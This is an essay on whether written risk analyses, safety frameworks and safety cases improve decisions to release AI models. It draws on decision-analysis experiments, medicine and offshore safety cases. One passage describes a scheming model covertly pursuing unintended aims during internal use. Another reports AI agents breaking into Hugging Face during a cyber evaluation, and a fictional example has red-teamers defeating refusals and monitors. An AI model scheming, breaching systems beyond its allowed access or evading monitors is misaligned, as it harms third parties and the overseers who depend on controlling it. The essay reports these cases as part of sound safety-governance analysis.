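# Do written risk analyses improve decisions to release AI systems?

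## Release decisions, risk documents and what "better" means

A release decision is a company's choice about who may use a powerful AI model it has trained, and on what terms. For these decisions, developers now write standing policies that set danger levels, reports on what particular models can do, and arguments that their safeguards are good enough. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, an intergovernmental meeting on AI safety, twelve companies published policies on catastrophic risk, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A risk document is any written analysis meant to inform a release decision.

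A risk document may inform a release decision by changing what the deciders think, or it may only set out, with test results attached, what they had assumed before anyone ran a test. To judge which happened, one needs to know what the decision consists of and what would count as making it better.

### What the developer chooses between

The developer can release the model to everyone, release it to some people, use it only inside the company, delay it, or withhold it. A company that releases a model to everyone by selling access through an app or a programming interface can monitor users and cut them off. If it instead publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy and retrain the model, and nobody can recall it. Release to some people usually means release to vetted customers, on the reasoning that they will not use the model for the harm in question.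 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes this idea among its possible safeguards as "trust-based access". A delay, unlike withholding, comes with some condition for ending it, but the two can look alike from outside. For example, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had "shelved" the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, which could mean that OpenAI had delayed the model or withheld it.

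Each of the five options also comes with conditions, such as monitoring, usage limits or tighter security, so there are more than five possible decisions. For example, releasing on schedule with a second layer of monitoring is a different decision from releasing on schedule without it.

The developer itself decides whether to release a system. At OpenAI, under version 2 of its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight. The people who read the analysis most closely therefore don't make the final decision, and leadership can reject a recommendation based on good analysis.

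Internal use belongs on the list because a model can do harm even if it has no customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the research group Apollo Research, describes how a company may privately use a model for its most valuable work, including automating AI research. If the model is scheming, meaning it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, the company may unknowingly let it help build its successors or even do the job of the company's safety researchers.

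OpenAI's own rules partly address this. Its framework covers significant agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that the company deploys only internally, provided they substantially advance the capability frontier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with alignment tests and close monitoring. OpenAI agents had already caused harm during testing. In July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation, as the evaluation organisation METR reported the following month.

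### Safety frameworks, risk reports and safety cases

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which levels of capability are dangerous and what the company must do when a model reaches them. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, uses two levels. A High model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model opens a new kind of route and needs safeguards during development too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its framework, so version 2 illustrates how frameworks work but may not reflect what OpenAI will do next.

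A risk report covers a particular model, or a company's models at a particular date. It describes what the model can do, how that could lead to harm, what safeguards there are against it and how much risk remains. These reports go by different names. OpenAI, for example, has Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports for its advisory group, Model Reports under European and Californian rules, and system cards for the public. The last step, getting from capability to remaining risk, is the hard one. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is only an input. It measures a source of risk, but a decision maker needs an estimate of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

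A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into narrower claims that would together make it true, each supported by its own tests or expert judgements. A safety case is written to support a conclusion, while a risk report need not be. Touzet and colleagues point out that a safety case does not aim to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and severity. They propose that developers build explicit risk models first and use the results in the argument.

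An example shows how the three should connect. The procedure is OpenAI's, but the model, scores and outcome are fictional. A developer wants to sell public access to a new model that might help an amateur make a known pathogen.

The framework already defines the High threshold, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers put laboratory-troubleshooting questions to a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. The model scores 71 per cent, and the company decided beforehand that a score of 60 per cent would mean a model may have crossed the threshold. The advisory group receives this result in a Capabilities Report and can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a slower and more expensive study, such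 as one in a working laboratory.

Suppose the group concludes that it has. The developer now needs safeguards, and its staff write a safety case with the main claim that public access will not appreciably raise the risk of an attack. Two narrower claims support this one. The first is that the model refuses dangerous requests even under clever prompting, and the second is that when a refusal fails, monitors catch the user before the model has given much help. Within two days, red-teamers, whose job is to attack the company's own system, find a phrasing that defeats both safeguards, so the safety case no longer supports its main claim. The group can ask for further tests of the safeguards or recommend different terms, such as access only for vetted laboratories. Leadership accepts the recommendation and does not release the model to the public.

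In this story the evidence changed the decision, because the public would have got the model if the red-teamers had found nothing. Real cases tend to show only parts of the chain from evidence to decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explains that further evaluations led the company to place its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models there, and that this called for stronger safeguards. This connects the evidence to a threshold and a requirement, but doesn't show what leadership would have done with Astra if nobody had written any of it down.

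### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act now requires some of this writing from providers of the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories must model the systemic risks of their systems. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, compliance in practice involves a public summary of the company's safety framework, a report on each covered model, and a written justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable. The justification includes foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

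California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, traces its design to the California and New York measures. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* puts the Illinois law's revenue threshold at $500 million a year.

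The audit requirement sets Illinois apart. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes a duty to have an independent third party audit safety practices every year. Tam dates the first of these audits to 2028 and calls them compliance audits. An auditor checking compliance may confirm that a company followed its framework exactly, even if the framework set the wrong standard.

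John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of the three state laws. He defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for more prescriptive rules. Under this approach the developer still makes the release decision, and the state makes that decision easier to see. The duties may not last in their present form. Congress has passed no comprehensive law, and a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, issued an explanation on 19 November under which more protective state laws would stand.

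### A good decision and a lucky one

A rational decision can turn out badly. Douglas Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson give an example in *Analysis Placebos* (INFORMS, 2009), in which someone is offered an even-money bet on one roll of a die and can choose "six" or "not six". "Not six" is the rational choice, even if the die then comes up six. With a dollar at stake, it has a 5/6 chance of winning a dollar and a 1/6 chance of losing one, for an average gain of about 67 cents a roll. Similarly, a careful developer may release a system and suffer an accident that it had good reason to think very unlikely, while a reckless developer may avoid one by luck.

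Hubbard and Samuelson add that this excuse works only for individual decisions. Over many rolls the people who bet on "not six" come out ahead, and people recognise a good method by its long-run results. But AI developers make few major releases and the worst outcomes are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer's release procedure is safe. Suppose each model that one developer's procedure lets through has a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious incident, and each model that another's lets through has a 1 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the first developer still has about a 60 per cent chance of a clean record after ten releases, and the second about 90 per cent. A clean record therefore favours the safer procedure by odds of only about 1.5 to 1, even though models released under the other are five times as likely to cause a serious incident.

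Clemen (2008), in *Improving and Measuring the Effectiveness of Decision Analysis*, proposes two standards for judging a decision method. Decision analysis is the formal method of breaking a choice into options, uncertainties and values, and comparing the options. A method is strongly effective if the people who use it achieve their objectives better in the long run. It is weakly effective if it leads to choices that people can be shown to prefer before anyone has experienced the consequences. The chapter, in Kugler, Smith and colleagues' *Decision Modeling and Behavior in Complex and Uncertain Environments*, requires that preference to come from informed judges, such as a panel that rates the options on several attributes.

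Hubbard and Samuelson use "weak effectiveness" more loosely than Clemen does, extending it to methods whose users are satisfied with the process and accept the result. It seems better to keep satisfaction separate. If outside experts would have made the same choice on the same information, that is some evidence that the choice was sound, but management's satisfaction is little evidence of that. Even Clemen's stricter version falls short of strong effectiveness, because a method can mislead people into thinking that an inferior option dominates the rest. He also found virtually no research comparing decision analysis with other methods on the strong standard.

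Whether a decision is better also depends on whose objectives count. Clemen judges a method by how well it serves the decision maker's goals. The typical goals he lists include profit, market share and stock price for corporations, and safety, health and fair processes for public policy. A document that helped a developer ship earlier than its rivals might serve the corporate goals well and the public ones very badly. Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt take no part in the decision, so a sensible standard for release decisions has to include their interests. It also has to include the interests of people who would have benefited from a model that was withheld, so a document that persuades nervous executives to release a harmless model has improved their decision.

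The comparison also needs a baseline. Clemen suggests comparing the expected value of the chosen option with that of the "momentum strategy", the course the organisation would have taken without the analysis. A workable definition for AI is that a release decision is better if, given what could be known at the time, it has a higher expected value for everyone it affects than the decision the same people would have made without the document.

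### Four things a document could improve

That definition concerns the decision as a whole, terms included. A document can help in four separate ways, and they need not go together:

- It can correct the deciders' beliefs. Executives who thought that their monitors caught nine attacks in ten may learn that the figure is six. They might release anyway, with a truer idea of the risk.
- It can change the choice itself, as when vetted access replaces public release in the pathogen example.
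- It can change the safeguards that go with the choice. The release date stays where it was, but the company fixes the monitors first. OpenAI's advisory group aims to make its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, so at that company one would expect to find more effects here than in cancelled releases.
- It can give outsiders something to check, even if nobody inside the company learns anything from it. OpenAI undertakes to publish its reasoning for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise where it sees a need.

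Anyone who looks only at whether a release went ahead will miss three of these. They can also conflict with one another. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk management supports regulatory compliance and assurance as well as internal decisions. A text that has to satisfy a regulator may be more guarded than a memo to colleagues, so a company could plausibly get better at documenting its reasoning while its executives learn less from the documents.

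### Perhaps the document only shows what people already thought

A sceptic can explain much of this more simply. The people deciding on a release already had a presumption, which included their beliefs, a view about who had to prove what, and the course of action they would have followed without the document. The document records this presumption, so it may be accurate and well argued and still have no effect on what happens.

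Suppose two developers have identical models and identical, inconclusive test results. One treats a model as dangerous unless it can rule the danger out, while the other treats a model as acceptable unless the tests show that it is dangerous. Both write honest reports, but they reach opposite decisions because they had settled on different burdens of proof beforehand. OpenAI describes a cautious presumption in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it states that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

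Risk documents can also differ in how they define the harms they cover. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Frontier Governance Framework's systemic risks include a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Because of these definitions, a company assessing the same model under both documents could find a scenario within the scope of one and outside the scope of the other, whatever its test results.

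The documents may still affect release decisions. Developers need evidence to apply a rule about the burden of proof, and one that demands proof of danger before stopping a release will stop if it gets that proof. A particular document did more than restate a presumption only if different evidence would have led to a different document and a different decision.

Even if the sceptic is right about a given case, writing the presumption down can be useful. A burden of proof is easier to challenge when it is stated than when it is only implied. If the written justification includes the conditions under which it fails, the company also has a reason to reopen the question when those conditions arise. OpenAI commits to updating its reports on models covered by the EU rules if something materially undermines the basis for accepting their risks. Writing a standard down also makes it easier to notice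 when the company relaxes it. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. A company could relax an unwritten standard without anyone outside noticing, and perhaps without many people inside noticing.

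## What tests of structured decision methods have found

Too few powerful AI models have been released to compare the results of those with careful risk documents and those without. Other fields have used structured methods for important decisions for decades. If those methods usually lead to better results, AI risk documents deserve some trust in advance; otherwise, anyone who expects such methods to work better in AI has to explain why.

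Clemen found that hardly anyone has tested structured decision methods by their results, partly because nobody can make the same decision twice. A patient who chooses surgery never finds out how the drugs would have worked, so a real test needs many people facing similar choices, random assignment to different methods, and years of follow-up.

Medical studies have come close to testing whether decision analysis improves patients' health. Clemen describes two studies in which it changed medical choices, one on screening or vaccination for hepatitis B and the other on treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Neither study followed the patients to see whether they became healthier. In another study, physicians diagnosed kidney lesions from old records without knowing how the cases had turned out, and they tended to be more accurate when they used decision analysis. More accurate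 diagnoses should lead to better treatment, but no patients were treated based on the diagnoses in this study.

At least one later experiment measured results. Camuffo and colleagues, in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), randomly divided 116 Italian start-ups into two groups and gave both a business course. One group also learned to state its business idea as a theory, draw hypotheses from it and test them rigorously. Over about a year, the founders in that group performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea. This is evidence that making people test their assumptions works well. But the experiment tested training rather than written analysis, and founders can learn within months whether customers will pay.

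### The college-admissions experiments

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP) is a popular method for choosing among a few options on several criteria. The user compares the criteria two at a time, judging which matters more and by how much, then compares the options the same way on each criterion. Software turns these judgments into a score for each option.

*The Impact of DSS Use and Information Load on Errors* (Williams, Dennis and colleagues, 2008) tested AHP software on a task with a known answer. Each of 64 business students had to choose one of four applicants to admit to a university. Three admissions officers had confirmed that one applicant was clearly the best, and only test scores and school grades were supposed to count. Half the students used the software and half used pencil and paper. Within each half, some students saw seven facts about each applicant, and others saw those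 seven plus two that were irrelevant to the decision.

With seven facts, 14 of the 16 students using pencil and paper chose correctly, compared with 10 of the 16 using software. With nine facts, 7 students using pencil and paper chose correctly, compared with 11 using software. Overall, each method produced 21 correct choices out of 32. Students using software took an average of 35 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for those using pencil and paper.

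The software users did seem to understand the problem better. They put about 79 per cent of the weight on the two criteria that mattered, while the other students put about 66 per cent on them. Some of this gap may come from a difference in measurement. The software calculated its users' weights from their paired comparisons, whereas the other students divided 100 points among the criteria on a questionnaire.

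Better understanding did not lead to better choices. Williams and colleagues suggest that the software reduced errors of reasoning but that its many extra steps introduced slips, such as mistyped entries. Their figures make this explanation hard to assess. Of the 11 wrong choices that software users made, the paper attributes four to slips in one count, five in another and 54 per cent in the text. They also classed an error as a slip whenever it fitted none of their other categories.

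The software's advantage with nine facts is interesting because real decisions usually involve even more information. But each condition had only 16 students, and one of the two extra facts was the applicant's extracurricular activities. A student could reasonably think these mattered, and the experiment would still count the resulting choice as wrong, so it partly measured whether students shared the admissions office's values.

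Williams and colleagues recorded the students' weights, choices and errors, and only speculate in their discussion that users may feel more confident and satisfied. Hubbard and Samuelson nevertheless cite the experiment as one in which satisfaction rose while decisions failed to improve, a finding the working paper does not contain. The abstract of the journal version, *The impact of DSS use and information load on errors* (2007), also reports no general support for the idea that such software improves decisions.

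*Analytic Hierarchy Process in Group Decision Making* (Hilmer, Aronson and colleagues, 1997), an earlier experiment by an overlapping team, did measure satisfaction. In it, 31 groups of six students did a similar task. Each student had a few basic facts about the applicants, plus other facts that nobody else in the group had. The students decided first alone and then together, with or without the software at each stage. The published proportions imply that 6 of the 17 groups that used the software together chose correctly, compared with 7 of the 14 that did not, a difference well within chance. Average satisfaction was lower among students who used the software at both stages (4.71) than in the other three conditions (about 5.5).

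In the same experiment, students who first used the software alone later shared fewer of the facts that only they knew. If this holds outside the laboratory, it is a reason to be cautious about asking specialists to finish their sections of a risk report before talking to each other.

Earlier results had also been disappointing. *The Use of Information in Decision-Making* (Todd and Benbasat, 1992) noted that experiments had not supported designers' assumption that people would use the extra analytical power of decision software to think more deeply and so decide better. According to Williams and colleagues, Todd and Benbasat's later work suggests that people use such tools in whatever way takes the least effort.

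### Kodak's billion dollars

In *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*, Clemen and Kwit (2001) used the company's own records to estimate that decision analysis had contributed around a billion dollars to Kodak over the decade. Clemen later explained that, for each decision, they took the expected value of the option Kodak chose and subtracted the average expected value of the other options in the analysis.

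Suppose analysts value three ways of launching a product at $30 million, $20 million and $10 million, and managers choose the first. Comparing that launch with the average of the other two puts the value of the analysis at $15 million. But the analysis added nothing if the managers would have chosen the $30 million launch anyway, and $10 million if they would have chosen the $20 million launch. Including a fourth option worth nothing would have raised the calculated value to $20 million without changing the decision. An AI developer could exaggerate the value of a risk report in the same way, by listing a reckless release among the options it rejected.

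Clemen's "momentum strategy" would be a better baseline, but only if somebody had written down the earlier plan. Even then, the billion dollars comes from forecasts made before the decision, not from results measured afterwards. Such forecasts also tend to overstate the value of the chosen option, because the option with the highest estimate is often one that the analysts overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

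*Making decision research useful* (2006) includes the Kodak study among several success stories that don't really document how the analysis influenced the decision-maker's actions or how much good it did. In the author's experience, which may not be representative, the satisfied clients are often the staff who commission an analysis rather than the people who make the decision.

### Decision analyses and later medical trials

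Doctors usually regard a systematic review of randomised trials, which brings together the trials on a treatment, as the best evidence on whether it works. *Concordance between decision analysis and matching systematic review of randomized controlled trials* (2014) used such reviews to check earlier decision analyses that had compared two or more treatments. The researchers found 87 suitable analyses among 42,704 search results and could match 28 of them to a later review. These 28 analyses contained 37 comparisons between treatments, and the later reviews agreed with 27 of the comparisons (73 per cent). In an earlier study by the same group, decision analyses agreed with single trials only half of the time.

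This suggests that decision analyses can often get the answer right before the best evidence arrives, but there are several reasons to be careful with the figure:

- It rests on 37 comparisons, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 57 and 85 per cent.
- There is no comparison with doctors who had no analysis. If they would have favoured the same treatments 80 per cent of the time, 73 per cent is poor.
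- Almost all of the analyses relied on published data, and a later review may include some of the same trials. Some of the agreement could then come from shared evidence rather than foresight.
- Pairs that studied closely matching patients agreed in 14 of 21 cases, while looser matches agreed in 13 of 16. The difference could easily be chance, but real foresight should, if anything, show up more clearly in the close matches.

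Analyses that used several sources of data did better than those that used one, although only four comparisons were in the single-source group. The review also does not cover whether any doctor read the analyses or changed a treatment because of them.

### Drug gates and surgical checklists

In 2011 the drug company AstraZeneca revised how it chose which projects to continue. Under its "5R" framework, staff had to ask whether a project had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan et al., 2018) reports that the success rate from candidate drug selection to completion of phase III trials, the large trials that usually come before approval, rose from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016.

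Unlike Kodak's figure, this one is based on the outcomes of real projects. A drug gate also resembles a release decision in some ways, because in both a group reviews safety evidence and decides whether to proceed. But the company had no control group, and it improved its drug modelling and safety testing in the same period. Its success rate had also started below the industry average, and a company will often improve after an unusually bad spell, whatever it changes. Finally, a firm can raise its success rate by dropping doubtful projects early, and nobody finds out which of those would have become useful medicines.

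The effect of a surgical checklist can depend greatly on the setting. The World Health Organization's checklist requires the surgical team to confirm basic points aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Haynes and colleagues, in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), studied 7,688 patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent.

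Urbach and colleagues, in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), compared outcomes before and after 101 hospitals introduced a checklist, using more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and complications fell from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, though the results don't rule out a modest fall in deaths.

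One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. Another is that the eight hospitals had joined a project to make the checklist work, while many in Ontario adopted it because the province had told them to report on its use. A team can complete the checklist without having the conversation it is meant to prompt. Both studies compared the same hospitals before and after, so they can't show which explanation is right. The second is worrying for AI because the law increasingly requires risk documents from developers that might not otherwise have written them.

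### A structured technique for intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts often have to choose between explanations on incomplete evidence, and mistakes can have very serious consequences. Intelligence agencies recommend a technique called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, in which an analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. The technique is meant to stop analysts from looking only for support for their first idea.

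Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested it in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). They gave a probability problem to analysts from the same cohort, some of whom had just been trained in the technique and used it, while the rest had no such training. As with the admissions software, the method improved people's grasp of the problem but not their answers. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained analysts.

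The researchers had more success when they adjusted the answers afterwards, by making each analyst's probabilities for the competing explanations add up to 100 per cent and then combining the analysts' estimates. This reduced the average error by 61 per cent. The experiment had only 50 analysts and one artificial problem with a calculable answer, so it is weak evidence about real intelligence work. Still, the corrections take little effort, and a developer could apply them to the estimates in a risk report.

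### Which parts of analysis have better support

One structured method is to break an estimate into parts. Hubbard and Samuelson cite research by MacGregor and others in which people estimated a quantity better when they estimated its components and combined them. The benefit was greatest for very uncertain quantities. It also depended on knowing how the components fit together, as people do when they add up the costs of a project. Often nobody knows how the possible steps from a model's capabilities to a disaster fit together.

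Splitting up a question can also change the answer for bad reasons. Clemen discusses support theory, a psychological account in which people judge a probability by how much evidence comes to mind. If s(A) is the support that a person feels for an event A, and the person then hears the same event described as "A1 or A2", the theory predicts

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2).

Someone may give a higher probability to "rain or frozen precipitation" than to "precipitation", although the two mean the same thing. Listing many separate routes to harm in a risk document might therefore raise the apparent risk, and grouping them under one heading might lower it.

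Craig Fox and colleagues found a related problem when they asked people about the closing level of the NASDAQ stock index. The answers depended heavily on the ranges people were offered. People seemed to start by giving every range an equal chance and then adjust too little. One remedy is to ask the question with several sets of ranges. Another, from Clemen and Canan Ulu, is to ask for the probability that either A or B happens, ask separately for the probability of B, and subtract. If an expert gives 40 per cent for "A or B" and 25 per cent for B, the indirect estimate for A is 15 per cent. The analyst then scales the indirect estimates to add up to 100 per cent. Clemen calls the evidence for this method preliminary.

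Calibration training also has support. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 90 per cent likely happen about 90 per cent of the time. Hubbard and Samuelson treat such training as proven, but Hubbard's firm sells methods of this kind. Clemen reports that short, simple training improved calibration in early studies, though not overwhelmingly. Asking experts the sort of question they meet in their ordinary work can also help, as can asking how many cases out of a hundred would turn out a certain way. But Clemen points out that it is hard to say what the hundred cases would be for a newly redesigned system in a nuclear reactor. A new AI model raises the same difficulty.

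Hubbard and Samuelson also point to statistical models, which have often predicted better than expert intuition since Paul Meehl's early comparisons. They report that in over a hundred NASA missions, simulations and models of past missions forecast costs, delays and failures better than project staff who scored risks on simple scales. Their source for the NASA result is Hubbard's own 2009 work, so an independent check would be useful. These models also need data on past outcomes, and there have been hardly any AI disasters to provide it.

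Better arithmetic also can't make up for biased inputs. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) observe in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* that when analysts ask experts and decision makers for numbers, they encounter the same biases they are trying to remove. Some of these biases come from faulty thinking and others from motives. Calibration training might help an honest expert who is overconfident, but it would do much less to correct one who wants the release to go ahead.

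### Confidence without accuracy

In three studies by Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (*Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence*, 2008), people's confidence rose more than their accuracy as they received more information relevant to a judgement. Hubbard and Samuelson attribute a stronger result to the paper, that decisions eventually get worse. Heath and Gonzalez similarly found in 1995 that talking to others made people more confident in their decisions without making the decisions better.

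Williams and colleagues cite a 1974 study by Jacoby and others in which consumers with more information made worse choices but felt more satisfied and more certain. J. Edward Russo re-examined the study that same year and argued that the extra information had helped. Confidence seems to be a poor guide to whether more analysis has improved a decision, but there seems to be less support for the claim that more analysis usually makes decisions worse.

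This is a particular problem for risk documents because they tend to get longer. Reading a 200-page report and discussing it with colleagues could each make an executive more confident, even if neither adds any information about the question that matters.

### What carries over to AI releases

Whether a result carries over depends on three conditions: whether decisions repeat, so people can compare many cases; whether feedback is quick, so they can correct their mistakes; and whether there are known right answers, so they can tell which decisions were mistakes. How well AI releases meet these conditions depends on the harm being considered, so the table has two rows for them.

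| Setting | Do decisions repeat? | Is feedback quick? | Is there a known right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions and intelligence experiments | Many people do the same task | Researchers can score answers at once | Yes, by design |
| Kodak's projects | Yes, over ten years | Often not | No, only forecasts |
| Medical treatments | Yes | No, trials take years | Roughly, from later trials |
| AstraZeneca's drug projects | Yes | No | Only for projects that continue |
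| Surgery | Yes, very often | Yes, usually within weeks | Mostly, from deaths and complications |
| AI releases: ordinary safeguard failures | Yes, across tests and users | Often within days or weeks | Often |
| AI releases: catastrophic harm | Rarely | Perhaps never before the disaster | No |

The better-supported techniques should carry over fairly well to ordinary safeguard failures, because staff can check their predictions against results. For example, they can predict whether red-teamers will break a filter within a week, or how many dangerous requests a monitor will miss in its first month. Calibration training and averaging several people's estimates both seem worthwhile for such predictions. A checklist could also help ensure that someone has switched on the monitors, provided that staff do the checks rather than just fill in the form.

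There is much less evidence about catastrophic harm. People who are well calibrated on safeguard failures may not be well calibrated on events that nobody has seen, and a company can't calculate a success rate from disasters that haven't happened. The findings about confidence are more likely to apply, because people can become overconfident in any setting, and with catastrophic harm there may be no feedback to correct them.

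The AHP experiments gave people with and without the software the same facts, to test whether a structure helps people use information they already have. A risk report may also contain the results of dangerous-capability tests that nobody would have run if the company hadn't needed to write the report. Those results could change the decision even if the report's structure adds nothing, so the AHP experiments don't show that AI risk documents are ineffective.

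## What safety cases have done in other industries

Since the 1950s, Britain has come to require safety cases in nuclear power, offshore oil, rail and defence. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It resembles an AI risk document much more than the college-admissions exercises do, because engineers write it about a real hazard and a regulator or customer often has to accept it before the system can operate. If safety cases have made these industries safer, AI developers have a good precedent for writing them.

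### Accidents and the rules that followed

On 6 July 1988 a disaster destroyed Piper Alpha, a large oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led a public inquiry, and the government turned some of his main recommendations into the rules described in the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). The rules came into force in May 1993, with the Executive as regulator. The operator of each installation had to show that it had adequate systems for managing safety and had reduced the risks from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. After November 1995 nobody could legally operate an installation unless the regulator had accepted its safety case.

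In British law, reducing a risk is "reasonably practicable" unless the cost and effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces this meaning to a 1949 court case over the death of a Coal Board employee. Under this rule, a platform owner can't refuse a £1.1 million repair just because it would bring only £1 million in benefits. Some risks are so high that the operator can't run the system at all. Below that level, the rule leaves a lot of room for judgement. For example, British Rail drew heavy criticism when it decided against a network-wide system of automatic train protection after calculating that it would cost far more than it was worth.

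Other industries also adopted safety cases after accidents. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to a licensing law two years later. A fire at King's Cross in 1987 and a crash at Clapham in 1988 changed how the railway industry assessed risk. Safety-case rules for the railways followed in 1994, when privatisation was splitting the network between companies. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment in 1996.

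Sujan and colleagues think that economic and technical change, as well as the accidents, led industries to adopt safety cases. A regulator that writes detailed technical rules has to keep rewriting them as the technology changes. With safety cases, it can set a goal and leave the operator to show how a particular system meets it. This reasoning is plausible, but none of the industries they reviewed had adopted safety cases because of evidence that safety cases worked. Lord Cullen also wanted the safety case primarily to assure the operator that its own approach was sound, and only secondarily to serve the regulator.

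### The offshore evaluation

For its 1995 evaluation, the Health and Safety Executive carried out two studies of its own assessment records and commissioned three from researchers at Aberdeen University. The researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies, asked the same companies about costs, and collected questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers, most of them while they waited for helicopters.

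The managers were broadly positive. They described greater awareness of risk, more systematic decisions, and safety spending focused on the most important problems. Most thought the biggest changes since Piper Alpha had been in attitudes and procedures rather than equipment. They also complained about bureaucracy, and managers of drilling companies doubted that rules written after a fire on a production platform suited their rigs. Companies often hired outside contractors to do the numerical risk assessment, so their own staff may have learned less from it.

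Seventy-two per cent of the workers said that requiring an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing or reducing the risks. But almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from the regulator, and more than a fifth thought the regulator wrote it, so their confidence is weak evidence that the documents were good.

The regulator also tried to estimate the effect on deaths. Thirteen safety cases had enough figures to compare the risk before and after the operator's planned improvements. One platform from 1978, for example, had 155 people on board and about 310 workers in total, including those on leave. According to its safety case, each worker had a 3.9 in 1,000 chance of being killed each year, or about 1.2 expected deaths a year across the workforce. After the planned work, the chance would be 0.83 in 1,000, or about 0.26 deaths a year. Across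 all thirteen installations, expected deaths would fall from 4 a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70 per cent.

These are forecasts by the operators and their contractors, and the operators needed the regulator to accept their safety cases. Three old platforms account for 82 per cent of the improvement. The starting figure also looks high. The thirteen installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so if they were typical, the industry should have expected about 50 deaths a year, as many as a Piper Alpha every three or four years. The old platforms may have been unusually dangerous, or the operators may have overestimated the risk. The regulator argues that many errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. If the operators overstated both figures by the same proportion, the 70 per cent would be unaffected, but the estimate of 2.81 lives saved a year would be too high.

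Even an accurate count of deaths before and after 1993 could not isolate the effect of the safety cases. Managers were also responding to the shock of Piper Alpha, to other new regulations, and to commercial reasons for modernising old platforms. Nine of the 21 companies said that the safety-case rules had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve gave the main credit to Cullen's report. Every installation in British waters had to have a safety case, so there was no similar group without one. Some companies had probably begun improvements before 1993 because they expected the rules, in which case the comparison would miss part of the effect.

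The regulator's questions about particular safety cases are better evidence, because they can be connected to particular changes. By March 1995 it had sent operators 588 written notes about problems that would or might stop it from accepting a safety case. Some of the resulting changes were substantial:

- The operator of a floating production platform replaced six mooring lines.
- The owner of a drilling rig agreed to add heat protection to the routes to the lifeboats.
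- Another rig owner had not shown that the risks to people were tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. It withdrew its safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

The last of these is close to a decision not to release a system. The change came about because someone outside the company challenged the finished document.

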